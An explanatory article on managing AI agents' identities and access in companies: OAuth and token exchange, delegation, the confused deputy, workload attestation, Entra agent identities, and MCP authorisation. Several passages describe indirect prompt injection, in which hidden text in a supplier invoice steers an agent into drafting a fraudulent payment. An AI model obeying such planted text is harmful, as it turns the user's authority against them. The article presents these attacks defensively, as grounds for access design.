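# Bringing AI agents under enterprise identity and access management: partial coverage, unmanaged agents and kill switches

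## How identity and access management works, and what an AI agent is

Identity and access management (IAM) is the set of systems and rules an organisation uses to identify people and software, grant them access to its data and programs, and revoke that access. Companies developed it mainly for employees, but they now also run AI agents, which are software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools with limited human supervision. An agent can do little without access to other systems, so IAM has to cover agents as well as staff.

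### An employee's account

*Introduction to identity and access management* (2018), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes IAM as the policies, processes and systems that link a person, or in some cases a system, to a set of permissions. Organisations typically manage those permissions through a joiners, leavers and movers process, which follows a person from hiring to departure. For example, a hypothetical wholesaler with a few hundred staff hires a clerk to deal with supplier invoices.

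When the clerk joins, a manager requests an account and an authorised person approves it. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of safeguards, requires this approval. The same entry also requires organisations to assign managers to accounts and specify each account's privileges. The wholesaler gives the clerk the role "accounts payable" rather than choosing permissions one at a time. The role allows the clerk to read the invoice mailbox, look up suppliers and purchase orders in the accounting system, and draft payments. Releasing a payment belongs to a different role, so that no single person can both draft and send one.

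Each morning the clerk logs in once, at the identity provider. This central service authenticates users and software and issues the tokens other systems accept. Instead of the clerk's password, the accounting system receives a statement from the identity provider with information about the login and sometimes about the person. NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity calls this statement an assertion.

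Authentication is proving control of the password, device or key that belongs to an account. Authorisation is the decision to grant access, which software usually makes by evaluating attributes such as a role. NIST defines least privilege as restricting users, "or processes acting on behalf of users", to the minimum access their assigned tasks need. An audit log is a chronological record of who did what. The NCSC recommends that an organisation be able to tie every action in a system to the user who performed it, for instance by linking access tokens to the calls a program makes.

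People who change jobs inside a company tend to keep their old permissions unless someone removes them. *Access control*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), therefore advises organisations to review access rights regularly, adjust them when staff change role, and remove leavers' rights in good time. When the clerk moves to sales, the wholesaler should remove the clerk's accounts payable role. When the clerk leaves the company, the wholesaler disables the account at the identity provider and changes any shared password the clerk knew.

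Each organisation decides how quickly this must happen. The NIST catalogue requires organisations to notify account managers when a user leaves or transfers, but lets them set the deadline in hours or days. A day's delay is often harmless when a clerk has left the job.

### How software gets access

Programs need access too, but they cannot type a password or answer a prompt on a phone. The oldest arrangement is the service account, an account that belongs to software, such as a nightly backup job. Service accounts have no hiring date or last day at work, so the events that prompt a company to review an employee's access never occur for them. The ICO advises organisations to segregate service accounts and deny them web and email access, so that data cannot leak out through them. An organisation cannot fully follow that advice for a program that reads invoices sent by email.

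Another common credential is the API key, a fixed secret string that gives whoever holds it access to a service, usually until someone replaces it. A developer can set one up simply by copying the string into a program's settings. Anyone else who copies it gets the same access, and the service cannot readily tell the two holders apart.

OAuth is a standard that gives one application limited access to another without a password, and it was created to avoid sharing long-lived secrets. The published version is *OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012). *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft successor, consolidates later amendments and drops features that proved insecure. It also lists the problems with giving an application a user's password. The application has to store the password and gains far more access than it needs. The user cannot withdraw access from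 that one application without changing the password, which cuts off all the others.

Suppose the wholesaler buys a program that files invoices, and the clerk wants it to read the invoice mailbox. An OAuth grant runs like this:

1. The program sends the clerk's browser to the authorisation server, the service that issues tokens (here, the company's identity provider). The request names a scope, meaning the kind of access the program wants: reading mail, and nothing else.
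2. The clerk logs in at the authorisation server and approves the request. The program never handles the password.
3. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the program with a temporary authorisation code.
4. The program identifies itself to the authorisation server and exchanges the code for an access token, a time-limited credential. The token goes straight to the program and does not pass through the browser, where others might pick it up.
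5. The program presents the access token to the mail server with each request. The mail server checks the token and its scope, and returns the messages.

Access tokens are short-lived so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. To save the clerk from logging in again each time one expires, the authorisation server may also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the program uses only to obtain new access tokens. The program never sends it to the mail server. The authorisation server sets the refresh token's lifetime and can revoke it early, for example when the clerk withdraws the program's access. Hardt and colleagues mention one possible policy under which a refresh token stays valid as long as the program uses it at least once every seven days, so a program in regular use could keep its access indefinitely.

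Hardt and colleagues explain that the authorisation server evaluates the access policy when it creates a token, and the mail server can then check only that the token is valid. Some tokens are reference numbers, which the mail server looks up with the authorisation server. Others contain the authorisation in signed form, and the mail server can accept these without contacting the authorisation server. With signed tokens, a change to the central policy may have no effect until the token expires, which matters when software must be stopped quickly.

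OAuth also covers programs that act with no user present. Under its client credentials grant, the program proves its own identity to the authorisation server and receives a token for access that the organisation arranged beforehand. Combining a service account with this grant gives software a centrally managed identity and short-lived tokens for the systems it uses, which is clearly better than keeping a key in a settings file.

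### What makes a program an agent

Definitions of an AI agent differ more in wording than in substance. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes systems that can make decisions autonomously and act with limited human supervision. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body (South, 2025), limits the term to software that acts on decisions its model makes while running. This definition excludes a chatbot that only returns text. It also excludes a script that pays every approved invoice on the first of the month, because a programmer fixed the script's steps in advance.

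In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) break an agent into a model, a memory, tools and an environment. The tools are functions that either fetch information (search, read a file) or change something (write a file, send an email, run a command). In their example of a request to update a file, the model plans the steps, then the agent calls a tool to read the file, generates new content and calls another tool to write it. They also describe different degrees of freedom for agents, from workflows with a fixed sequence set by a developer to workflows the model makes up as it goes.

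Each combination of AI application and data source used to need its own connector. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to replace these connectors with a single open standard, as its *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains. The official overview from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project calls the AI application the host. For each outside system, the host opens a client that connects to an MCP server, a small program in front of, say, a database or a mailbox. The server offers tools the model can call, data to read and reusable prompt templates. In July 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits, though that figure includes automated downloads and can't be converted into a number of agents.

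### One task, step by step

The invented wholesaler now gives part of the clerk's work to an invoice agent. The agent reads supplier invoices from email, checks them in the accounting system and prepares payments for a person to release.

The task starts when the clerk types, or a timer sends, an instruction to process this morning's supplier invoices. The host passes the instruction to the model with a list of available tools, including each tool's name, description and expected inputs. The model returns a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the mail search tool and gives today's date. The model holds no password or token, and nothing has happened outside the host yet.

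The host then sends the call to the mailbox's MCP server, and the agent uses a credential at this step. For remote servers, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to attach the access token to every request and the server to check that the authorisation server issued the token specifically for that MCP server. The MCP server runs the search and returns two invoices. The host adds them to the model's input and runs the model again.

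If the first invoice matches an order on file, the model's next call looks up that order in the accounting system, using a different access token, and the call after that drafts a payment. If the second invoice gives a new bank account for a familiar supplier, the model might look up the supplier's record, search older mail for notice of the change, or end the task by asking the clerk a question. The model makes this choice, not a programmer. Because the invoice's text is part of the model's input, a fraudulent supplier can write instructions into it to try to steer the next call, an attack that researchers call indirect prompt injection.

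Besides the login just described, the MCP server usually has to authenticate to the accounting system. South found in 2025 that MCP had not fully standardised this step, so many implementations relied on custom code. The MCP specification directs servers that run on the same machine as the agent to take credentials from their local environment, which in practice can mean an API key that the identity provider never issued. Authorisation is also optional in the protocol. The invoice agent may therefore depend on several credentials from several places, and an administrator who looks only at the identity provider might find only one of them.

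Access control applies to an agent's calls. The accounting system can refuse a call that exceeds the token's scope, but it cannot check the reasoning behind a call within that scope. A person could catch some of the problems it misses. The Model Context Protocol specification *Tools* (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call.

### Where agents strain the machinery

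Least privilege requires knowing in advance what access a task needs. Booth and colleagues say it is an open question how to set minimum access for an agent whose model picks the steps, since the required actions may not be fully predictable at deployment. An organization can grant broad access at the start or let the agent request more as it works, which MCP supports. When a token's scope is too narrow, the server can refuse the request and name the scope it needs, and the client then seeks a new token that covers both the old scopes and the new one. Permissions accumulate over a long task, as they do for an employee who changes departments and keeps the old access. Setting minimum access is easier for an agent with a narrow job. The wholesaler can allow only the few tools that invoice work requires, and an MCP server can show the model only the tools its token permits.

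Speed is a separate problem. A clerk might draft thirty payments in a day, but if the invoice agent made one call a second, it could make 3,600 calls during an hour's delay in withdrawing its access. Notice periods that suit a departing employee may therefore be too long for an agent. Human approval does not scale easily either. South expects users to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents multiply, and to start approving them by reflex. The Agentic AI Foundation also points out that traditional OAuth deployments often assume fairly short interactions between a user and an application, whereas an agent's task may last much longer, span several systems and need new privileges partway through. Such a task can continue after its first access token expires, which gives developers a reason to give agents refresh tokens.

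Agents can also start other agents. A host may split the morning's invoices among forty sub-agents, one for each supplier, and shut them down when they finish. An employee's account begins with a request and an approval, but a sub-agent may start without either. IAM has some provision for this, as the NIST catalogue includes an option for automatically creating and deactivating accounts, at the moment of use, for previously unknown entities. The organisation has to write the rules for this beforehand. Deciding what access a sub-agent should inherit is harder, and South describes chains of delegation that lack clear mechanisms for narrowing the scope at each step. If all forty reuse the token of the agent that started them, the accounting system's audit log records all their work under one name, which may be the clerk's, depending on how the wholesaler set up the agent.

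## Under whose identity an agent acts

The invoice agent makes every call to the mailbox or the accounting system under an account that the wholesaler chooses. Organisations currently use four arrangements.

The quickest option is to let the agent use the clerk's account. The clerk copies a personal API key into the agent's settings, or the agent works in a browser where the clerk has already logged in. South notes that a browser agent bypasses the controls that services place on their APIs, and that its clicks are nearly impossible to tell from the user's.

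The agent can instead log in with a service account that several programs share. Suppose the wholesaler already has one called finance-batch, which produces the monthly supplier statements and copies the ledger to a backup each night. The account has all the access the agent needs, and no employee has to be present.

An agent can also take the identity of the application or machine it runs on. *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, a guide from the consultancy Infosys, describes how this works under SPIFFE, an open standard. When the program starts, it presents evidence of its code, its platform and how it was launched. An attestation service checks the evidence and issues a short-lived identity document, so nobody has to store a password that could be copied. But the document identifies the running software, so it may not distinguish two agents that run identical code with different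 tools and policies.

The remaining option is to give the agent its own identity, an entry in the identity provider for that agent alone. Microsoft's *What are agent identities* describes such entries in Entra, the company's identity provider. When a user builds an agent with Copilot Studio, a low-code tool, the agent receives an agent identity and Entra records the user as its sponsor.

For the invoice agent, the choice has these consequences:

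| The agent uses | What it can reach | What the log shows | Who answers for it | What else stops if the account is disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk's account | Everything the clerk can, including personal mail and staff pages | The clerk | The clerk, even for drafts the clerk never saw | All the clerk's own work |
| The shared account finance-batch | Everything any program on that account needs | finance-batch | Whoever set up finance-batch, who may know nothing about invoices | Supplier statements and the nightly backup |
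| The identity of its server | Everything the server's software may reach | The server or application | The team that runs the server | Every other program that relies on that identity |
| Its own identity | What the wholesaler granted the agent | The agent, and the clerk too if the token names both | The agent's recorded sponsor | Only the invoice agent |

The bottom row depends on the wholesaler writing a narrow grant. If it copies the permissions of finance-batch to the new identity, the agent has the same access as before, and the wholesaler gains only a clearer log and a separate way to switch the agent off.

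### Impersonation and delegation

When an agent works for a person, it can act as that person or under its own name. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines both arrangements. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published it as RFC 8693. In impersonation, the agent receives all the person's rights within a defined context and is indistinguishable from the person there. In delegation, the person gives the agent some rights, but the agent keeps its own identity and everyone involved understands that it is representing the person.

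An agent that impersonates its user need not get all of that user's access, because an organisation can limit the token to a few actions, a few minutes or a single use. This reduces the possible damage, but the accounting system's log still shows only the user. An agent that acts purely on its own behalf uses neither impersonation nor delegation.

Token exchange is a request to the identity provider to swap one token for another. Suppose the clerk has logged in and the invoice agent needs to reach the accounting system:

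1. The agent's host sends the identity provider the clerk's token, labelled as the subject token, and the agent's own token, labelled as the actor token. It also names the accounting system and the scope it wants.
2. The identity provider validates both tokens. The clerk's token may contain a "may_act" field naming who is eligible to act for the clerk, and the provider can use it to refuse an agent that is not there.
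3. The identity provider issues a new token for the accounting system. Its own policy determines whether this token names both parties.

The actor token is optional. If the developer omits it from the host's request, delegation is impossible, and a successful request produces a token that impersonates the clerk.

An invented delegation token for the invoice agent might contain the following:

```
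{
  "iss": "wholesaler-identity-provider",
  "aud": "accounting-system",
  "sub": "clerk-0417",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "scope": "orders.read payments.draft",
  "nbf": 1796634000,
  "exp": 1796634600
}
```

- "iss" is the issuer. The accounting system checks that it trusts this identity provider and that the provider's signature is genuine.
- "aud" is the audience, the system the token is for. The mail server should reject this token.
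- "sub" is the subject, the person on whose behalf the call happens.
- "act" is the actor, the party now using the subject's authority.
- "scope" lists the permitted actions: reading orders and drafting payments.
- "nbf" and "exp" are the times before and after which the token is invalid, in seconds since the start of 1970. This one works for ten minutes on the morning of 7 December 2026.

Without the "act" field, this would be an impersonation token, and the accounting system could not tell the agent from the clerk. When several agents pass work along, "act" fields can be nested, but Jones and colleagues require the receiving system to base its access decision only on the current actor and the token's main fields.

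The exchange happens once, and afterwards the two tokens are largely independent. Revoking the clerk's original token does not generally revoke the new one unless the organisation has built a way to pass the revocation on, so short token lifetimes matter.

Not every issuer uses "act". Microsoft's *Agent token claims* puts the user's identifier in "oid" and the agent's in "azp" (or "appid" in older tokens), and another field marks the actor as an agent. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft since adopted by a working group, puts the agent in "client_id" and the user in "sub". McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent these relationships across token types. A company that accepts tokens from two issuers may have to configure its logging to read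 different fields for each, and a log that records only the subject will show only the clerk even when the token names both the clerk and the agent.

### Whose rights apply

Delegation also limits what the agent can do. Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* calls this limit the "least privileged intersection". An application acting for a signed-in user may do only what both its own granted permissions and the user's privileges allow.

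Suppose the clerk and a warehouse supervisor both use the invoice agent. The agent can also read supplier contracts, because it does so for the purchasing manager.

| Right | Clerk | Supervisor | Agent | Agent for clerk | Agent for supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Look up purchase orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Draft payments | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
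| Read supplier contracts | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Request leave | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

An agent acting for a clerk can do only what both its own grant and the clerk's permissions allow. It cannot request leave, because nobody granted it that right, and it cannot fetch a contract, because the clerk may not read contracts. If the finance director, who can do almost everything, uses the agent, the agent's own grant is effectively the only limit.

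An organisation can narrow an agent's access further for a single task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a research survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), describes a task grant as part of the user's authority, delegated under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. The scope in the token above works this way, covering orders and payment drafts but not the mailbox.

When an agent impersonates a user, its own permissions no longer limit it, so it can do whatever the user can within the token's scope. If the agent uses a shared service account instead, the user's permissions don't apply, and the accounting system gives the agent the same access whoever asked.

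### The confused deputy

Losing the user's side of the overlap creates a problem much older than AI agents. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had given its compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, permission to write in a system directory, where the compiler kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no authority to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

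Hardy found no faulty line in the code that wrote the output. That code had been correct until Tymshare added the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from both the company and the user, and no way to specify which to use for a particular write.

The invoice agent can fail in the same way. If it runs under the finance-batch account, and that account can open supplier contracts, the warehouse supervisor can ask the agent to summarise a contract the supervisor is not allowed to read. The contract archive receives a request from finance-batch and returns the file. With delegation, the archive would receive a token naming the supervisor and reject the request. Infosys reports that many organisations give agents broad service-account access regardless of who is asking.

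The overlap rule gives less protection against indirect prompt injection. If hidden text in an invoice leads the agent to draft a payment to a fraudster, the accounting system accepts the call, because the token correctly names the clerk and the agent and both are allowed to draft payments. The rule stops the supervisor from exceeding their own rights, but a supplier whose text reaches the model can still use the clerk's rights. The rule does limit the harm, because neither the clerk nor the agent can release the payment.

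Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. A user who wanted debugging output would have had to pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have had none to pass. Infosys recommends a similar grant for high-value actions, covering one operation on one resource and expiring when the operation finishes. The wholesaler could issue a token that permits one draft, for one invoice, to the bank account already on file. Issuing such a grant requires knowing the operation beforehand, which is feasible for a payment but much less so for the searching and reading that come before it, because the model picks those steps as it goes.

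Before adopting capabilities, Tymshare added a way for the compiler to declare which of its two authorities it was using. Some of Tymshare's applications soon needed more than two authorities.

### Many users, no user, or a team

An agent that serves forty clerks in forty separate sessions fits the model well enough if the organisation keeps what the agent read in one session out of the others. Each session has its own token and its own overlap.

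Permissions are harder to handle in a shared conversation. South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The agent works under the officer's permissions, so it could post salaries that most of the channel isn't allowed to see. No standard method exists for restricting the agent to the permissions that everyone in the channel shares, and an agent restricted this way might be of little use. If the clerk and the supervisor in the table above shared a channel, the agent could only look up purchase orders there, and adding more people could only reduce its permissions further.

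Products let the person who sets up an agent choose whose identity it uses. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes two settings for each connected app. With an end-user account, each person logs in, and with an agent-owned account, everyone uses one shared connection. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, agents in Slack, the workplace chat service, generally rely on shared connections or ones their builder configured, because Slack cannot pause a run while someone authenticates.

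No user is present to delegate access during an overnight run. If the invoice agent starts at two in the morning, the clerk is not logged in, and Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* advises that delegated access is usually a poor choice for such automation. The wholesaler could still use delegation, since Jones and colleagues allow for refresh tokens when the user is absent. The log would then attribute the drafts to the clerk's authority, even if the clerk were on holiday. It seems more accurate to let the agent act in its own name under the client credentials grant. But the user's permissions would then no longer limit the agent, so its own permissions would have to set all the limits. For the night run, a sensible set of permissions might cover only drafts for suppliers already on file, below a set amount.

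The same agent may act on behalf of a clerk during the day and under its own identity at night. In Microsoft's tokens, the type field is "user" when the agent acts for a person and "app" when it acts on its own.

South describes an agent that onboards a new employee over days or weeks, arranging equipment, an HR record and benefits. South argues that such an agent needs a durable identity distinct from that of the person who started the task, and a way to reach a human when a step requires exceptional approval, such as a signing bonus above the limit. The agent could request approval through Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, an OpenID standard that sends the request to a person's own device while the agent continues working. Kasselman and colleagues caution that the standard does not fit well when the need for confirmation arises midway through a task.

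Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* describes an agent for team channels in Slack that has its own account in each system it uses. It posts in Slack as the Claude app, proposes code changes on GitHub under a Claude account, and queries the company's data under a service account that an administrator sets up. Administrators decide what the agent may do, independently of the people in the channel. Because the agent holds nobody's personal credentials, people in the channel cannot use it to reach another member's private documents.

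This solves the chief financial officer's problem but only part of Hardy's. Anyone who can address the agent can use its rights, so adding someone to the channel may in effect give them access to the company's data. An organisation that runs a team agent this way should review the channel's membership as it would an access list. It also needs a record of who asked for what, because the receiving system's log may show only the agent.

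### The case for an identity of its own

Kasselman and colleagues would require every agent to have exactly one identifier that stays the same for the life of the identity. The first reason for a rule like this is accountability, because the wholesaler needs to be able to tell whether the clerk or the agent drafted a payment. Few people would dispute the need for accountability in software that handles money.

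A log can distinguish two actors only if they appear in it under different names, so Infosys allows no exceptions to its rule that agents never share credentials. Permissions also attach to identities. If the invoice agent uses the clerk's account, the wholesaler cannot block the agent from the clerk's personal mail without blocking the clerk too. Withdrawing access has the same problem, since disabling finance-batch would also stop the statements and backups that depend on it.

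An agent therefore needs its own identity if the organisation wants to trace, limit or stop it separately. This doesn't mean that every agent needs one, since an agent that summarises public price lists, for example, gives the wholesaler little to trace or limit. The case for giving every agent an identity also assumes that nobody can reliably tell in advance which agents will come to matter. That is plausible, because users give agents new tools and the model chooses how to use them, but it is the weakest step in the argument.

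The argument also assumes that the receiving systems read the agent's identity. An old accounting package that accepts one API key cannot distinguish between agents. South suggests placing a gateway in front of such a system to check the agent's token, record who is calling and substitute the key the package expects. Other systems require a human-style user account. For these, Entra lets an organisation pair an agent identity with a special user account, which the token still marks as an agent's.

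One objection to giving every agent its own identity is identity sprawl. Infosys cites a 2025 industry survey in which machine identities outnumbered humans by more than 80 to 1, with nearly half holding sensitive or privileged access. Adding an entry for every agent gives reviewers more to review. Defenders can answer that the agents exist whether or not the directory lists them, and that fifty agents behind one service account are harder to review than fifty entries with named owners. Microsoft adds that organisations can create agent identities in bulk, apply one policy to all of them and retire them without leaving credentials behind. But bulk creation in one vendor's directory does not address South's warning that vendors are building proprietary identity systems and that an agent might eventually need dozens of identities to operate.

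Another objection is that some agents exist too briefly to register by hand. Microsoft says an agent might last minutes, and an automated workflow might create and destroy agents thousands of times a day. The usual reply is to register a template, which Entra calls a blueprint, and let software issue identities from it with credentials that expire automatically. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) found a weakness in Entra's design. The blueprint holds the authentication credentials, so an attacker who obtains them may affect every agent identity created from it, even though each identity has its own permissions and is logged separately.

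Cost is the most practical objection. To use Entra's agent identities, an organisation's users need a Microsoft Agent 365 or Microsoft 365 E7 licence, although the agents need none. Some security features require further licences. Open standards such as SPIFFE are an alternative, but somebody has to run the service that issues the credentials. Infosys warns that an outage of that service can halt every agent that depends on new credentials.

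Infosys proposes matching controls to the agent's risk. A read-only reporting agent would get longer-lived tokens and lighter checks than an agent that writes and runs its own code. Under this approach, the wholesaler could give the invoice agent its own identity, a named sponsor and ten-minute tokens, and let the price-list agent run under its server's identity.

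## How an agent is enrolled, authorised and retired

When an agent has its own identity, someone has to manage that identity for as long as the agent runs. Like a service account, an agent has no hiring date or last day at work to prompt a review of its access, so the wholesaler has to create equivalent events itself. This example follows Entra's rules because Microsoft has documented the full lifecycle.

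### From registration to retirement

The wholesaler first registers the invoice agent, recording its name, its purpose (preparing supplier payments for a person to release), the systems it uses and the people responsible for it. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* distinguishes owners, the technical administrators who run the agent, from sponsors, who are responsible on the business side for its purpose, its access reviews and whether it is kept. Microsoft requires at least one sponsor for each agent identity. The wholesaler names a developer as owner and the head of accounts payable as sponsor. Copilot Studio would have recorded whoever built the agent, perhaps the clerk, who has little say over whether the company still needs it.

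The wholesaler also has to decide who may register agents. According to Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a third-party log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, one Entra setting lets any user create a blueprint, the template for agent identities. With the setting off, only people with certain administrative roles can. Open registration admits agents that nobody has vetted, but a strict rule may tempt a busy department to skip the directory and use an API key instead. Registering an agent in Entra may not be enough, because Microsoft also tells developers to register a new blueprint in a second list, the Agent 365 registry, so that administrators can find and manage the agent.

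The agent then needs a credential, which in Entra belongs to the blueprint. Microsoft says that agents inherit the OAuth permissions granted to their blueprint, so the wholesaler should not build the price-list agent from a blueprint with permission to draft payments. Microsoft also says that agents under development in the same project on Foundry, its platform for developers, share one identity, and that each gets its own only when a developer publishes it. Until then, a log that records only the identity does not show which agent acted.

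Entra grants access in bundles called access packages, which can contain group memberships, API permissions and directory roles. The agent or its sponsor can request a package, or an administrator can assign one. An agent's own request goes to approvers the organisation has designated, and it leaves a better record than a developer quietly adding a permission.

The wholesaler sets the package to expire in six months, which takes the place of a review. As the date approaches, Entra notifies the sponsor, who can request an extension, though this may need fresh approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access, whereas a service account normally keeps its access until somebody removes it. One overlooked email can therefore stop the company's payment runs, so the wholesaler would be wise to name a second sponsor.

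End dates do not remove the identity itself. Entra has an inactivity policy for that, still in preview in late 2026, which administrators have to switch on. According to Entra Diff, the policy notifies the owners after 60 days without activity, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. This should catch agents that everyone has forgotten, but it will miss an agent that keeps running after its purpose has gone, such as one that searches the invoice mailbox every night although suppliers now use a web portal. A separate preview feature, which periodically asks for confirmation that an agent is still needed, suits that case better.

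When a sponsor leaves the organisation, Entra transfers sponsorship to the sponsor's manager. The agent therefore always has a responsible person, but the manager may never have heard of it, so a clear statement of purpose in the original entry is useful. Microsoft describes this transfer for departures. To cover internal moves, such as the head of accounts payable changing departments, the wholesaler should make reassigning agents part of its movers process.

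To retire the agent, the sponsor disables its identity. Entra Diff records that sponsors can disable an agent, but only an owner or administrator can enable it again. This seems sensible, since stopping an agent by mistake usually does less harm than restarting one by mistake. If nobody misses the agent after a few weeks, the owner deletes it. The wholesaler also has to find any access that Entra didn't issue, such as an API key for an old accounting package or an account with an outside supplier.

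SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) is a standard that lets a directory automatically create, update and remove accounts in other companies' software. If the clerk leaves, the wholesaler disables one directory entry and SCIM updates every connected application. South recommends SCIM for managing agents centrally too, but SCIM's core schema, an IETF standard since 2015, defines users and groups and has no type for an agent. A company can enrol the invoice agent as a user, but the record then lacks the fields that would mark it as software and name its sponsor. Several IETF drafts since 2025 have proposed an agent type. Even a finished standard would help only where the application's vendor had implemented it.

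### Proving identity without a stored secret

Even with short-lived tokens, an agent has to prove who it is before the identity provider will issue one. If it does this with a password in a settings file, an attacker can steal the password instead. Workload attestation replaces the password with facts about the running program that another party can check. The SPIFFE standard defines the resulting identity documents, and SPIRE is open-source software that issues them.

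SPIRE consists of a central server and a helper program on each machine. (SPIRE's own term for the helper is "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.) For the invoice agent the process runs as follows:

1. An administrator writes a registration entry on the SPIRE server. It pairs the name "invoice-agent" with conditions: the machines the program may run on, the operating-system account it uses and the exact packaged copy of its software.
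2. When a machine starts, its helper proves to the server which machine it is. On a rented cloud server it can present a document signed by the cloud provider, and on company hardware it can use a key locked inside a security chip.
3. The server checks this proof and sends the helper the registration entries that apply to that machine.
4. The invoice agent starts and asks the helper for an identity over a connection inside the machine. It presents no password.
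5. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end of the connection, then looks up that process's account and software package.
6. If these facts match the entry, the helper hands over a signed identity document in the name of "invoice-agent". The document is either a certificate with a private key or a signed token.
7. The agent presents the document to the identity provider, which checks the signature against SPIRE's public keys and returns an access token.
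8. The helper renews the document before it expires. SPIRE's certificates last an hour by default.

The evidence in step 5 comes from the operating system, so a program cannot obtain the name just by claiming it. An attacker who controls the whole machine can still falsify that evidence and obtain the identity of anything registered to run there. Attestation also shows only which software is running, not what the model has read, so every check above still succeeds if hidden text in an invoice redirects the agent.

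The wholesaler can use SPIRE only on machines it controls. If it rents a finished agent from a software company, it depends on that company's method of proving the agent's identity. The technique is mature, though its use for AI agents is recent. The SPIFFE specifications come from a project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body for cloud software, and companies have run SPIRE in production for years.

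### Reaching an outside application under MCP's rules

Suppose suppliers' drivers record deliveries with an outside company, the delivery service, and the invoice agent should check that goods arrived before it drafts a payment. The delivery service offers an MCP server. The Model Context Protocol rules for remote servers extend the OAuth grant described earlier, mainly so that a client and a server that have never met can find each other's details:

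1. The agent's client calls the MCP server without a token. The server refuses and returns the address of a file describing itself, usually along with the scopes the call needs.
2. The client reads the file, which names the authorisation server that issues tokens for this MCP server.
3. The client fetches that authorisation server's own description and notes its identifier.
4. The client identifies itself. It may have an ID agreed in advance, or it may use as its ID a web address where the authorisation server can read a description of the client.
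5. The client opens the clerk's browser at the authorisation server. The request names the MCP server that the token is for and includes a scrambled copy of a one-time secret.
6. The clerk logs in and approves the access.
7. The browser returns an authorisation code, which may come with the identifier of the server that issued it. The client compares this with its note from step 3, so that a hostile server cannot pose as the real one.
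8. The client sends the code with the original one-time secret and receives an access token for that MCP server alone.

An older option in step 4, dynamic client registration, lets any client enrol itself and receive credentials immediately. South criticised it in 2025 for creating large numbers of anonymous clients, and the current rules keep it only for compatibility. Model Context Protocol (2026) also clarified that a client must store its credentials separately for each authorisation server and never reuse them with another.

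The MCP server must not pass the clerk's token to any other system. If the delivery service stores its records with another company, it needs a different token to fetch them. This rule removes one easy way to create a confused deputy, a server that accepts a token meant for something else and acts on it.

These rules come from the Model Context Protocol's 28 July 2026 revision, which is still current. In November its maintainers moved to two releases a year and scheduled the next for 30 March 2027.

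### Deciding access centrally: Cross App Access

In step 6 the clerk gives approval to the delivery service, and the wholesaler's identity provider is not involved except perhaps to log the clerk in. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, point out that the identity provider behind both applications cannot see such a connection between them. The Model Context Protocol maintainers list the consequences for a company: access is whatever each employee happened to authorise, security staff have no central record, and an employee can connect a personal account to a work tool. When someone leaves, the company has to revoke access service by service.

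Parecki and colleagues' draft moves the decision to the identity provider. Okta, a company that sells identity software, markets the method as Cross App Access. It requires some preparation. The agent's application and the delivery service must both already use the wholesaler's identity provider for login, the application must have a registration with each of them, and an administrator must have allowed the application to act for users at the delivery service with stated scopes. Then the messages run in this order:

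1. The clerk logs in to the agent's application through the identity provider, which returns a signed assertion about the clerk, addressed to that application.
2. The agent calls the delivery service, which refuses and points to its authorisation server, as before. The server's description shows that it accepts the new kind of grant.
3. The application sends the clerk's assertion to the identity provider and asks for a grant. The request names the delivery service's authorisation server and the scopes the agent wants.
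4. The identity provider checks that the assertion was issued to this application and applies the administrator's policy. It can refuse, reduce the scopes or demand a stronger login.
5. If the policy allows the request, the identity provider returns a signed grant, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant of the draft's title. (A JWT is a signed token in a standard format.) The draft's example lasts five minutes, and it works only at the delivery service's authorisation server.
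6. The application presents the grant there and authenticates itself. The server checks the signature, the intended recipient and the application's identity, then matches the clerk to a local account.
7. The delivery service applies its own rules as well. It may narrow the access further or refuse it, and otherwise returns an ordinary access token.
8. The agent calls the delivery service with the token.

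The clerk sees one login and no consent screen. The wholesaler's administrator sees much more than before:

| | Ordinary user consent | Cross App Access |
|---|---|---|
| Who allows the connection | The clerk | An administrator, through a policy |
| What the identity provider can record | The clerk's logins | Also each request for a grant, with the user, application, destination and scopes |
| Which account the clerk connects | Work or personal | The work account |
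| Where the company withdraws access | At each outside service | At the identity provider, for a person, a group or an application |
| The agent's individual calls | Only the delivery service's log shows them | Only the delivery service's log shows them |

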